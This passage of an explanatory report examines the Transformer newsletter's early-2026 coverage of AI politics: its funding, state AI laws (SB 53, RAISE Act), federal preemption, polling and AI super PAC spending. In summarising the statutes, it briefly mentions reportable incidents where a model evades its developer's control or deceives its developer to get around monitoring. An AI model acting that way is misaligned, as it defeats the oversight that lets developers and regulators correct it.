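# The Transformer newsletter, January to March 2026: state AI laws, political money, the Pentagon dispute and the India summit

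## What Transformer is and how it reports

Transformer is an online newsletter about the politics of artificial intelligence, unrelated to the neural-network design of the same name. Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at *The Economist*, started it in 2024 and edits it from London. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that also pays for reporting on AI in other newsrooms. In the first quarter of 2026, Transformer followed, among other stories, the federal effort to override state AI laws, the money that AI companies and their critics put into congressional races, a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. How reliable its accounts are as evidence depends on the source of each fact and, its critics would add, on who funded the reporting.

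### History, staff and readers

Transformer began as a weekly summary of AI news that Hashim sent privately to hundreds of people in the field for about a year. In the launch post, he opened it to the public as a policymakers' briefing focused on AI safety, the study of how advanced systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. He was also a journalist in residence at Tarbell during 2024. The residency became a permanent job running the publication, according to Manifund's September 2025 fundraising appeal, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

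Transformer relaunched the same month. Until then it had been mostly one person writing once a week. Hashim announced in the relaunch post that a team would now also publish reported features and analysis, plus opinion pieces from outside contributors. Jasper Jackson came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor, and Jamie Condliffe, who had worked at the *New York Times*, took on the opinion section. Celia Ford, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience, joined from the San Francisco Bay Area to cover technical and policy developments.

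Late in 2025 the newsroom had three people and an obvious gap in its Washington coverage. Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter* advertised for a fourth, who would live in or near the capital and cover the White House, Congress and the key states. Roush (2026) reported on 3 February, in *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter*, that Veronica Irwin had got the job. She had covered cryptocurrency regulation, which was useful preparation because some of the consultants who ran crypto's political campaign now work for the AI industry. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote much of the quarter's coverage, and Issie Lapowsky contributed a profile of Chris Lehane, the political operator who leads global affairs at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

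Transformer had just over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025, according to Tarbell's appeal. By 9 April 2026 it had over 11,000, with particular growth in Washington, and was aiming for 20,000 by the end of the year, according to a job advertisement in Transformer (2026). AIWI, a group that campaigns on whistleblowing in AI companies, gave a higher figure of over 13,000 in December 2025. Unless subscribers left or the two counts measured different things, one of them is wrong, and the publisher's later figure is the safer one. Either number is small for a news outlet, and Transformer bases its claim to influence on who its subscribers are. Its late-2025 recruitment advertisement listed senior officials in the US and British governments and leaders at every major AI company, but gave no breakdown.

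### The political setting

Congress had passed no general AI statute when the quarter began. California and New York had each enacted a transparency law for large AI developers (SB 53 and the RAISE Act), and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Much of the industry wanted Congress to go further and preempt state laws, which means overriding them with federal law. Congressional elections were due in November 2026, and money reached them through two kinds of organisation. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, whereas an advocacy nonprofit, classed as a 501(c)(4) under US tax law, need not. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explained that such a nonprofit need not reveal how much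 it has raised and spent until it files an annual report with the tax authorities. Some of its spending becomes public earlier only if it goes directly to elections, for instance to buy campaign advertisements or as a gift to a PAC that must disclose it. The two forms often work together. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC network, has a nonprofit arm called Build American AI, and Public First, which favours AI safeguards, is a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs.

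### Two formats, three kinds of item

Subscribers receive two or three emails a week, including the weekly edition on Fridays. The weekly edition opens with a few headlines and a signed commentary called "The Big Story", followed by dozens of items of one or two sentences on policy, lobbying, companies, job moves and research. The other emails carry features, which include investigations, profiles, explainers and opinion pieces, each on a single subject. The weekly edition also lists that week's features, so readers can find all of Transformer's work there, though some of it only as a listing.

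The edition of 30 January 2026 contained original reporting, summaries of other outlets' work and signed opinion. The original reporting was in a linked Transformer article, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, in which Hashim investigated the Digital First Project, which presented itself as a nonprofit working for market-friendly technology policy. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, had since taken charge of Build American AI. Hashim found that Digital First was not a separate legal entity. Leamer told him it was a project within American Resolve, an advocacy nonprofit that a vice president of the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory had set up in 2022. Hashim's main finding, from American Resolve's tax filings, was that most of its spending went to Targeted Victory. The consultancy received $200,405 of the $266,405 American Resolve spent in 2022, when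 nothing went to payroll, and $344,038 of $399,473 in 2023.

The filings are public, so anyone can check those numbers. They do not show what Targeted Victory did with the money, so Hashim wrote that the nonprofit "appears to be" a channel for funding the firm. The headline is less careful because it uses the present tense, although the latest filing is for 2024 and gives total spending of $157,500 without a breakdown by recipient.

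The same edition of Transformer, *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, included a typical summary about the AI Overwatch Act, Representative Brian Mast's bill on exports of AI chips. In three sentences, it relayed a report by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that the bill was in limbo, with two committee chairs supporting it, the administration opposing it, and Mast trying to win over two cabinet members. Transformer added no reporting of its own. Most of the edition consists of items like this, and many don't name an outlet in the text, giving only the word "reportedly" with a link. Each of these items is as reliable as the story it summarizes, so a claim that appears in both Punchbowl and a Transformer summary of Punchbowl's story still has only one source.

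Hashim wrote the signed opinion, which gave the edition its title. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a 20,000-word essay on the catastrophes that advanced AI might bring. He recommended transparency laws first, with binding rules to follow once the evidence was in. Hashim objected to the timing. Amodei expected "powerful AI" in one or two years, but California had passed SB 53, a fairly light law, only in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the easy step took that long, Hashim argued, nobody should count on passing binding rules, the harder step, in less than a year. He also gave Amodei's reasons for going slowly: laws that prescribe too much too early can end up as "safety theater", and legislators find them difficult to undo. The commentary offers no new facts, and its argument doesn't need them. Its weak point is that Hashim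 judges legislative speed by one state's experience, which leaves open how fast a legislature might move after a serious accident.

An item's format does not reliably show whether it is reporting or opinion. Irwin's signed commentary in Transformer's early March edition judged the strategies of the rival super PACs, but it also quoted a representative of Public First who had spoken to Transformer. In a second signed piece, she quoted a former colleague of Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. Both passages are original reporting, though they appeared in a space for opinion. Opinion also appeared among that week's stand-alone pieces, which included Hashim's argument that OpenAI had misled the public about its contract with the Pentagon.

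### Who pays

Transformer carries no advertising and accepts no sponsorship. Its policy, *Editorial standards and ethics*, names Coefficient Giving as the primary funder. This foundation manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and Transformer's "About" page still used that name. The policy is dated as last updated on 8 September 2025, two months before the foundation changed its name (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so somebody revised the text without changing the date. The slip is minor, but the same policy promises readers clear notice of updates to stories.

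Funding figures exist only for Tarbell as a whole. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* records $25,993,457 in grants from eleven funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million, or 89 per cent. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety work, supplied another 8 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave $150,000, less than 1 per cent. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates that grant to 2024. Losing the Future of Life Institute's support would therefore have little effect on Tarbell, but it could hardly survive in its present form without Coefficient Giving.

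Transformer's policy bars funders from choosing or reviewing stories, and gives the newsletter the same independence from Tarbell. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or hold AI-related funds. Anyone an article criticises must get a chance to respond before publication. Writers must disclose the relationship when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. The early March edition followed this rule. Its item on a declaration organised by the Future of Life Institute included a note that the institute funds Transformer's publisher.

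### What disclosure settles

Transformer's donors have a stake in what it covers. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn pay for much of the AI safety movement, which was one side in most of the quarter's disputes. Leamer raised this when Hashim asked him for comment on American Resolve, saying that Transformer's backers were "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI" and naming Open Philanthropy, Tarbell and the Center for Effective Altruism. Hashim was once head of communications at the Center, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. He printed Leamer's reply with a link to the full list of Transformer's donors. Leamer declined to name the donors of his own three organisations. His statement did not dispute the figures from the tax filings, and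 who funds Transformer doesn't affect whether those figures are right.

Others had made the same criticism of Tarbell's fellowships, which pay reporters to work in outside newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. This is weak evidence of influence, because AI reporters commonly cover those topics and the review did not compare the fellows with other reporters. Semafor's media editor, Tani (2025), described a stronger example in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. OpenAI had complained to NBC News that a Tarbell fellow wrote the network's story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits, one of which, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director,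 answered that OpenAI was attacking the reporter's funding because it could not fault the findings. Tani credited the fellows with real scoops but still advised editors to think twice about taking journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view.

Neither article reported that a donor had altered a story, and neither was about Transformer. A fellow at NBC answers to editors who do not depend on Tarbell, whereas Transformer's editor sits on Tarbell's leadership team, so the separation between publisher and newsletter depends partly on one man. But Transformer is open about its viewpoint, while NBC's readers had no reason to suspect one. Transformer says that AI might soon reshape society and that this could carry society-wide risks. It also hires with those views in mind. Tarbell says that it does not select fellows for ideological alignment, but the advertisement for Irwin's post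 listed sympathy with Transformer's "core mission and views" as one sign of a good candidate. The views are mild enough that many people in the industry hold them, but a newsroom that shares its donors' premises can reflect them in its coverage without being told to.

Disclosure does little about that kind of influence, which works through the choice of subjects, because a note can appear only in a story that someone has commissioned. Transformer's rule also covers only stories about its funders. It does not cover stories about the funders' opponents, such as the American Resolve investigation, which included the donor list only because Leamer had raised the matter. Nor does it cover other groups that depend on the same foundation's grants, or Anthropic, although Tani described Open Philanthropy as having ties to the company. Hashim's commentary on Amodei mentions no such link.

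That commentary is also some of the best evidence against a simple charge of bias. Hashim accused Anthropic of watering down bills and of taking money from undemocratic states while warning about them. In the March edition, Irwin discussed reports by Bloomberg and Politico that undercut Bores's account of why he had left the software company Palantir. Leading the Future was spending to defeat Bores at the time. Both writers were willing to embarrass people on the safety side. But Hashim's complaint was that Anthropic asked for too little regulation, a criticism that AI safety donors would readily accept.

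Tarbell has since expanded its funding. In October 2026 it announced at least $10 million in grants to newsrooms and new media ventures by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described the center as close to the AI safety movement. Transformer's weekly edition draws on the press these grants are meant to support, and its disclosure rule does not require a note when it summarises a story that Tarbell, its publisher, helped pay for.

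## Laws, bills and polls: federal preemption, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Readers can check most of Transformer's reporting on state AI laws against the public statutes. Its forecasts about Congress could not be tested until the end of 2026, and the headline numbers from the period's polls overstate what the polls show.

### What the two laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Most of its definitions and duties match California's word for word, as a comparison of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* with the archived statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows.

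Both laws cover anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it addresses that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's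 or user's control. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. Roughly every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both make a company's own framework binding, so breaking it can bring a fine, but neither sets a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. The company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. AI companies do loosen such promises. Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its safety policy to drop a commitment to pause development.

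The main differences are these:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
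| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| State's first public summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, naming major owners |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 set that date, replacing the original start of ninety days after the bill became law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which the law firm Wiley published after the signing, gives the same date. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a January 2026 alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, gives 1 July 2027.

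### Hochul's rewrite

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. In December, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul wanted to replace the entire text with SB 53, almost verbatim. Lapowsky relied on two anonymous people who had reviewed the governor's edits, and Hochul's office would not discuss the details. But Bloomberg Government saw the proposed changes itself and described the same plan in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), so the central claim does not depend on Lapowsky's sources.

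Apart from some academic exceptions, the legislature's version applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training compute, whatever its revenue. It prohibited the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while Hochul proposed a cap of $1 million. Unlike Hochul's text, it also covered "knowledge distillation", the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so that the law would reach companies such as China's DeepSeek.

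Lapowsky overstated one of her comparisons when she wrote that the new language would require incident reports only after harm had occurred. Three of the four kinds of incident in California's definition do require harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which a company must report even if nobody is hurt. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

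Lapowsky's sources also expected Hochul to refuse any compromise, but legislative leaders got her proposal strengthened before she signed the bill on 19 December, according to City & State New York (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that the final law still has California's definition of which models are covered. The law also lacks the release ban, the distillation clause and the largest fines. But it has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53, a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations and an office that can add reporting requirements by regulation. One source had told Lapowsky that there was little difference between signing Hochul's text and vetoing the bill, which would be a harsh judgment of the final law.

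Hochul's reasons for intervening are less certain. One source guessed, as a "gut reaction", that Leading the Future had scared her with its attack ad against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. But Bores had held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000, and Hochul's office denied that donations affect her decisions. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

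SB 53, the model for the rewrite, had been in force for only three months when the quarter ended, and most of its early results are not public. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from public-records law, and California's first anonymised summary of incidents comes in 2027. Until then the public sees only what companies publish. In April 2026 Transformer covered the 244-page "system card" that Anthropic issued for its Mythos Preview model, a type of document that SB 53 accepts as a transparency report. The card is poor evidence that the law changed anything, because major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, as California's legislators wrote in the statute. Disclosures from a company that had published little before 2026 would be better evidence.

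### The campaign to override state laws

A clause in SB 53 makes it yield to any federal law that preempts it. By the end of 2025, Congress had twice declined to pass such a law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating the first attempt that summer, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that lawmakers kept preemption out of the annual defense policy bill in early December.

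Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that each delay hurt the industry, because AI was becoming less popular and politicians would grow more nervous about favouring it. It also predicted that President Trump would be wary of advice from the industry's allies in future, because endorsing the effort had made him look weak. On 11 December, however, he signed an executive order that pursued the same goal without Congress.

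The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, operational from 10 January 2026, to challenge state AI laws in federal court. The task force could argue that these laws unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce or that federal law preempted them, according to The Next Web (2026). Agencies were to target laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress had enacted no such standard, and a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 stayed in force.

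The White House also pressed state legislators directly. In February it sent a letter opposing an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. The bill covered only frontier developers and capped penalties at $1 million. Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) noted that the letter gave no legal rationale. The executive order had named only Colorado, so many people had expected the administration to target Democratic states. The White House also pressured Florida, another Republican-controlled state.

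Representative Jay Obernolte of California, a Republican who wanted a compromise, seemed to be losing influence in Congress. He was looking for a national framework that would work alongside state law, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). An anonymous Democratic aide described him as "sort of sidelined" in *The Hill Republican who could get deal* (2026). A Democratic aide's account is weak evidence of what Republicans were doing among themselves, but the two proposals that defined the debate in March came from other people.

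On 18 March Blackburn released the first, a discussion draft of about 300 pages called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would write the president's executive orders into law. The White House followed on 20 March with a four-page framework. According to the National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), the two differed on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what users post. Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026) listed the framework's seven subjects, including children's safety, jobs and preemption.

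The framework justified preemption on the grounds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It therefore held that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* noted that the White House would still let states enforce general child-protection laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably not survive, because they deal with how companies develop and test models.

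Transformer ran a separate feature on the framework and collected reactions in its 27 March edition. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, called it "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech". Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, counted 26 uses of the phrase "Congress should" and said that getting lawmakers to write the laws was the hard part. The edition also relayed reports that House Republicans planned formal talks with Democrats, and that more than two dozen House Democrats had introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

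A week later, one of the newsletter's top headlines was that Senator Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had signalled openness to the framework. This report also came from another outlet, and the remark Lawfare quoted was mild: the framework "identifies key areas to address". Transformer did warn in its summary that talks faced significant obstacles and that the most likely vehicle was the year-end defense bill.

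### The argument over a deal

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would cost companies more than one set and slow the United States in its competition with China. Leading the Future made this argument when it described the RAISE Act as part of a "patchwork". Supporters of state laws accepted some of it, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* said that almost everyone agreed a federal standard would be better.

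State laws on frontier safety differed little in early 2026. The California and New York laws nearly match, most of their duties do not apply to smaller companies, and both states may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. State rules on other subjects varied more. In Transformer, Veronica Irwin described three bills before the Illinois legislature alone. One resembled SB 53 but added child-safety plans with outside audits, another would expose developers to class actions, and a third would shield developers from liability if they followed light safety protocols. Irwin had started from a tip that lobbyists were working with legislative leaders to soften the state's bills, but she told readers she could not confirm it.

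Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, two writers on AI policy, urged safety advocates to accept broad preemption in return for federal regulation of frontier AI. Leicht reasoned that as AI became a bigger political issue, worries about children and jobs would crowd out worries about catastrophe. He expected the new super PACs to weaken the advocates further, so he thought they should settle early, even if that meant abandoning their allies. Hashim summarized and rejected the case for such a deal in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* in October 2025.

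Hashim doubted the threat. The industry's super PACs were copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group, and he thought the evidence that Fairshake had swung elections was weak. He also noted that supporters of the 2025 moratorium had not found even 50 votes in the Senate, and that a future attempt would probably need 60, the number required to end debate on an ordinary bill. He expected Democrats to demand exceptions to preemption, each of which would lose Republican votes. Finally, he argued that advocates who betrayed their partners would have no partners in the next fight.

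He proposed a smaller trade instead, which he wrote "could actually pass". Congress would pass transparency rules, give the government's AI testing centre (CAISI) a formal legal basis, and perhaps require testing. In exchange, it would preempt state laws on those subjects only.

Events in mid-2026 were largely consistent with his vote count. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that on 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* said the draft got a "tepid response". By then Blackburn was negotiating a separate package with the White House that included children's online safety and protections for creators. Her spokesperson told Axios that the package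 was not "blanket pre-emption" (*Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026). Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) concluded that even with the courts and Congress involved, a president would need votes from both parties.

By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed broad preemption, and the main proposed frontier AI bills would have left stronger state laws in place. Hashim's forecast had held for fourteen months. But his own bargain had not become law either, so the breadth of preemption cannot fully explain the lack of legislation. Congress may have been unable to pass any major AI bill.

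Hashim had also moved closer to Leicht's position. In October he had agreed that other concerns would drown out frontier safety, but concluded that advocates therefore needed the wider coalition even more and were negotiating from strength. By 3 April 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on data centres, he was calling safety concerns "a very junior partner" in that coalition. He quoted Leicht's explanation that environmental and labour groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies. He still thought the populist movement might be the only way to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda, but called the foundations of a lasting alliance shaky.

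### Amodei's timetable

Hashim's commentary of 30 January argued that Dario Amodei's transparency-first policy did not match his forecast. The statutes support that argument better than Hashim's own example did. Amodei expected "powerful AI" in one or two years, meaning between early 2027 and early 2028. California's first public summary of incidents is due at the start of that period and New York's at the end. The RAISE Act will take effect a year and a half after it passed. Legislators who waited for official evidence before drafting binding rules would therefore be starting at about the time Amodei expected the rules to be needed.

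New York's abandoned release ban, on the other hand, is a fair example of the kind of badly designed early rule Amodei warned about. It would have left companies, and eventually courts, to decide which risks were "unreasonable" when there was no agreed way to measure them. Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified here, whatever her other motives. A legislature could address it with a narrower rule, such as mandatory outside testing, which commits the state to less than a ban does.

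Hashim's sharper point in Transformer was that Amodei never settled on a reason for going slowly. The essay sometimes treats starting with transparency as the wise course, and sometimes as the most that politics will allow. Anthropic is right not to seek early binding rules if they would be unwise, but if they are only unpopular, it could spend money and influence on building support for them, which is what Hashim wanted.

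### What the polls measured

Polls offer some evidence on whether such rules are unpopular. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 6,799 likely voters. In competitive House districts, 62 per cent preferred a ban to no regulation. The sample is large enough that chance is not the main concern. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, or 2.4 points for a group a quarter as large.

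The poll offered only two extreme answers, so people who wanted moderate rules had to pick the one they disliked less. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 10 want a ban, 15 want no regulation and 75 want something in between. If 52 of those 75 would choose a ban over no regulation, the poll would show 62 per cent support for a ban, although only 10 per cent want one. The result is good evidence that doing nothing is unpopular, and a candidate in a close race could use it as such. It doesn't measure support for a ban, for SB 53 or for preemption, and it cannot show whether anyone would change their vote over AI.

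Advocates also choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Transformer's article on the RAISE Act cited polling in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed the bill. Few voters have read the bill, so support on that scale depends heavily on how the pollster describes it.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, polled on preemption and found that Trump voters in Republican states generally opposed it. The Transformer edition of 30 January reported this in one sentence, without percentages, sample size or question wording. The institute also took a side in the debate. In March it helped launch an alliance of conservative groups that planned to spend more than $10 million on AI advocacy. The alliance's chief executive accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty". The finding is nonetheless plausible, since some Republican politicians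 were publicly taking the same position. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, argued that spring that states must keep the power to pass their own AI laws.

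## Spending records: AI money in the 2026 elections

Federal records show which candidates the AI super PACs supported or attacked and how much each PAC spent. They are less complete on where the money came from, and they cannot show whether the spending changed a result. Transformer's spending figures are therefore easy to check, but its judgements about influence needed other evidence, much of which came only with the later elections.

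### From donor to advertisement

A super PAC that receives money from a nonprofit must report the gift to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the report names only the nonprofit, not its donors. When the super PAC buys an advertisement, it files another report with the amount, the date, the candidate and whether the ad supports or opposes that candidate. Anyone can use the two reports to trace the ad back to the nonprofit.

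Donors who give directly to a super PAC are named in its reports, though sometimes too late to inform voters. A group that raises and spends money shortly before a primary may not have to file a fundraising report until after the vote. In Illinois, for example, the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC sent over $5 million to two other groups just before the congressional primaries, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

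### Transformer's tracker

In early March Transformer launched its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, a dashboard that gathers the FEC filings in one place. According to *About This Tracker*, software collects new filings every six hours for a "curated set" of PACs with known ties to the AI industry. The tracker counts spending for or against candidates, transfers between PACs, and donations by employees of AI companies, whom it identifies by the employer they name. Each spending entry links to its filing. One entry records that Think Big, a Leading the Future affiliate, spent $256,692 against Alex Bores on 16 March. By 10 April the dashboard showed $11.71m in total, with $8.15m from groups Transformer labels "pro-innovation" and $3.56m from "pro-safety" ones.

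The tracker covers only federal elections and only the PACs on its list. It therefore leaves out California Leads, a super PAC that Google and Meta funded with $10m to back "pragmatic" candidates for California's legislature, as Transformer noted in January. It also leaves out ads about issues rather than candidates, such as those promoting data centres as a source of jobs, on which Meta spent $6.4m in the last two months of 2025.

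### The two networks and their case

Leading the Future began in August 2025, modelled on the cryptocurrency group Fairshake, according to Fortune (2025). Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a Fairshake spokesman and once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory. Think Big spends on Democrats and American Mission on Republicans. According to FEC filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25m each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25m.

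Public First Action has a similar structure, with the nonprofit at the top. It sends money to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, a bipartisan PAC.

Each network presents itself as a defence against the other side. Moffatt and Vlasto told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that a "vast force" wanted to slow down AI, keep American workers from its benefits and create a patchwork of regulation, and they promised to be "the counterforce". Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quoted the passage. Public First Action's spokesman said it was amplifying public demand for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First Action's PAC, said he wanted to counteract the industry's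 political spending and that Leading the Future had particularly motivated him.

Public First did start later, which supports its account of the super PAC race. But Moffatt and Vlasto were talking about a wider movement, and philanthropists had been funding AI safety advocacy well before August 2025.

### How much Leading the Future had

Three figures for the network can look contradictory: $125m raised, over $50m raised, and $49.6m in cash. Common Dreams reported the $125m, which is best read as an announced total. By April the network was announcing more than $140m for itself and its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Such totals can include unpaid pledges and gifts to a nonprofit arm that publishes no donor list.

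Receipts were much lower than the total the network had announced. Transformer put them at more than $50m on 6 March, and Axios reported that the main super PAC took in $25m during the first quarter. Even if those sums do not overlap, they total roughly $75m, little more than half the announced amount. The rest must be some mixture of pledges and money held by affiliated PACs and the nonprofit.

The $49.6m was the balance left on one date after spending. It was down to about $31m in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

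Transformer seems to have included a fundraising target in its total for money raised. *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that AI groups had raised more than $175m by February and spent only $9.36m of it. A correction on 10 March changed the figure in a heading to $125m, but the text kept the higher number. The $50m difference matches the amount that Public First had been hoping to raise in January.

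### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20m on 12 February. Many accounts linked the company directly to the candidates. Fortune (2026) presented the primary in New York's 12th district as a battle between companies like Anthropic and companies like OpenAI. Transformer's March edition described the super PACs as funded by a nonprofit "whose only disclosed donor to date is Anthropic", without mentioning any limits on the gift.

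Anthropic (2026) said in July that both of its gifts to Public First Action were exclusively for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* had reported a restriction on the February gift and quoted wording that covered federal elections.

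The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign ads, but the gift can still help candidates indirectly. If Anthropic pays for polling and issue advertising, the nonprofit can send more of its other donors' money to the super PACs. By April, the nonprofit had sent them at least $5.5m. Transformer reasoned that all of this must have come from other donors, whose names are not public, because Anthropic's gift was off limits. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen, who had given openly, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

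Transformer found this secrecy awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future's super PACs named all their donors, but its nonprofit arm did not. The article also pointed to other gaps in the industry side's disclosure. The Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity", which let OpenAI say it was staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

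Some people at Anthropic did pay for election work. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research there, and the researcher Peter Lofgren gave directly to the network's PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1m. Amodei therefore helped fund the super PACs, but the company's $20m did not go to them.

Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80m, of which Anthropic had still given only its original $20m (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic announced its second $20m on 21 July, arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough for models this capable and that the gift would help draw attention to the policy debate.

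### American Resolve and Targeted Victory

Tax filings are often the only public record of a nonprofit's finances, and they arrive late. When Hashim investigated American Resolve in January 2026, its newest filing covered 2024, before Leading the Future existed. The group's filings recorded the payments to Targeted Victory, as well as income of $505,000 in 2022 and $547,000 in 2023 from donors it did not name.

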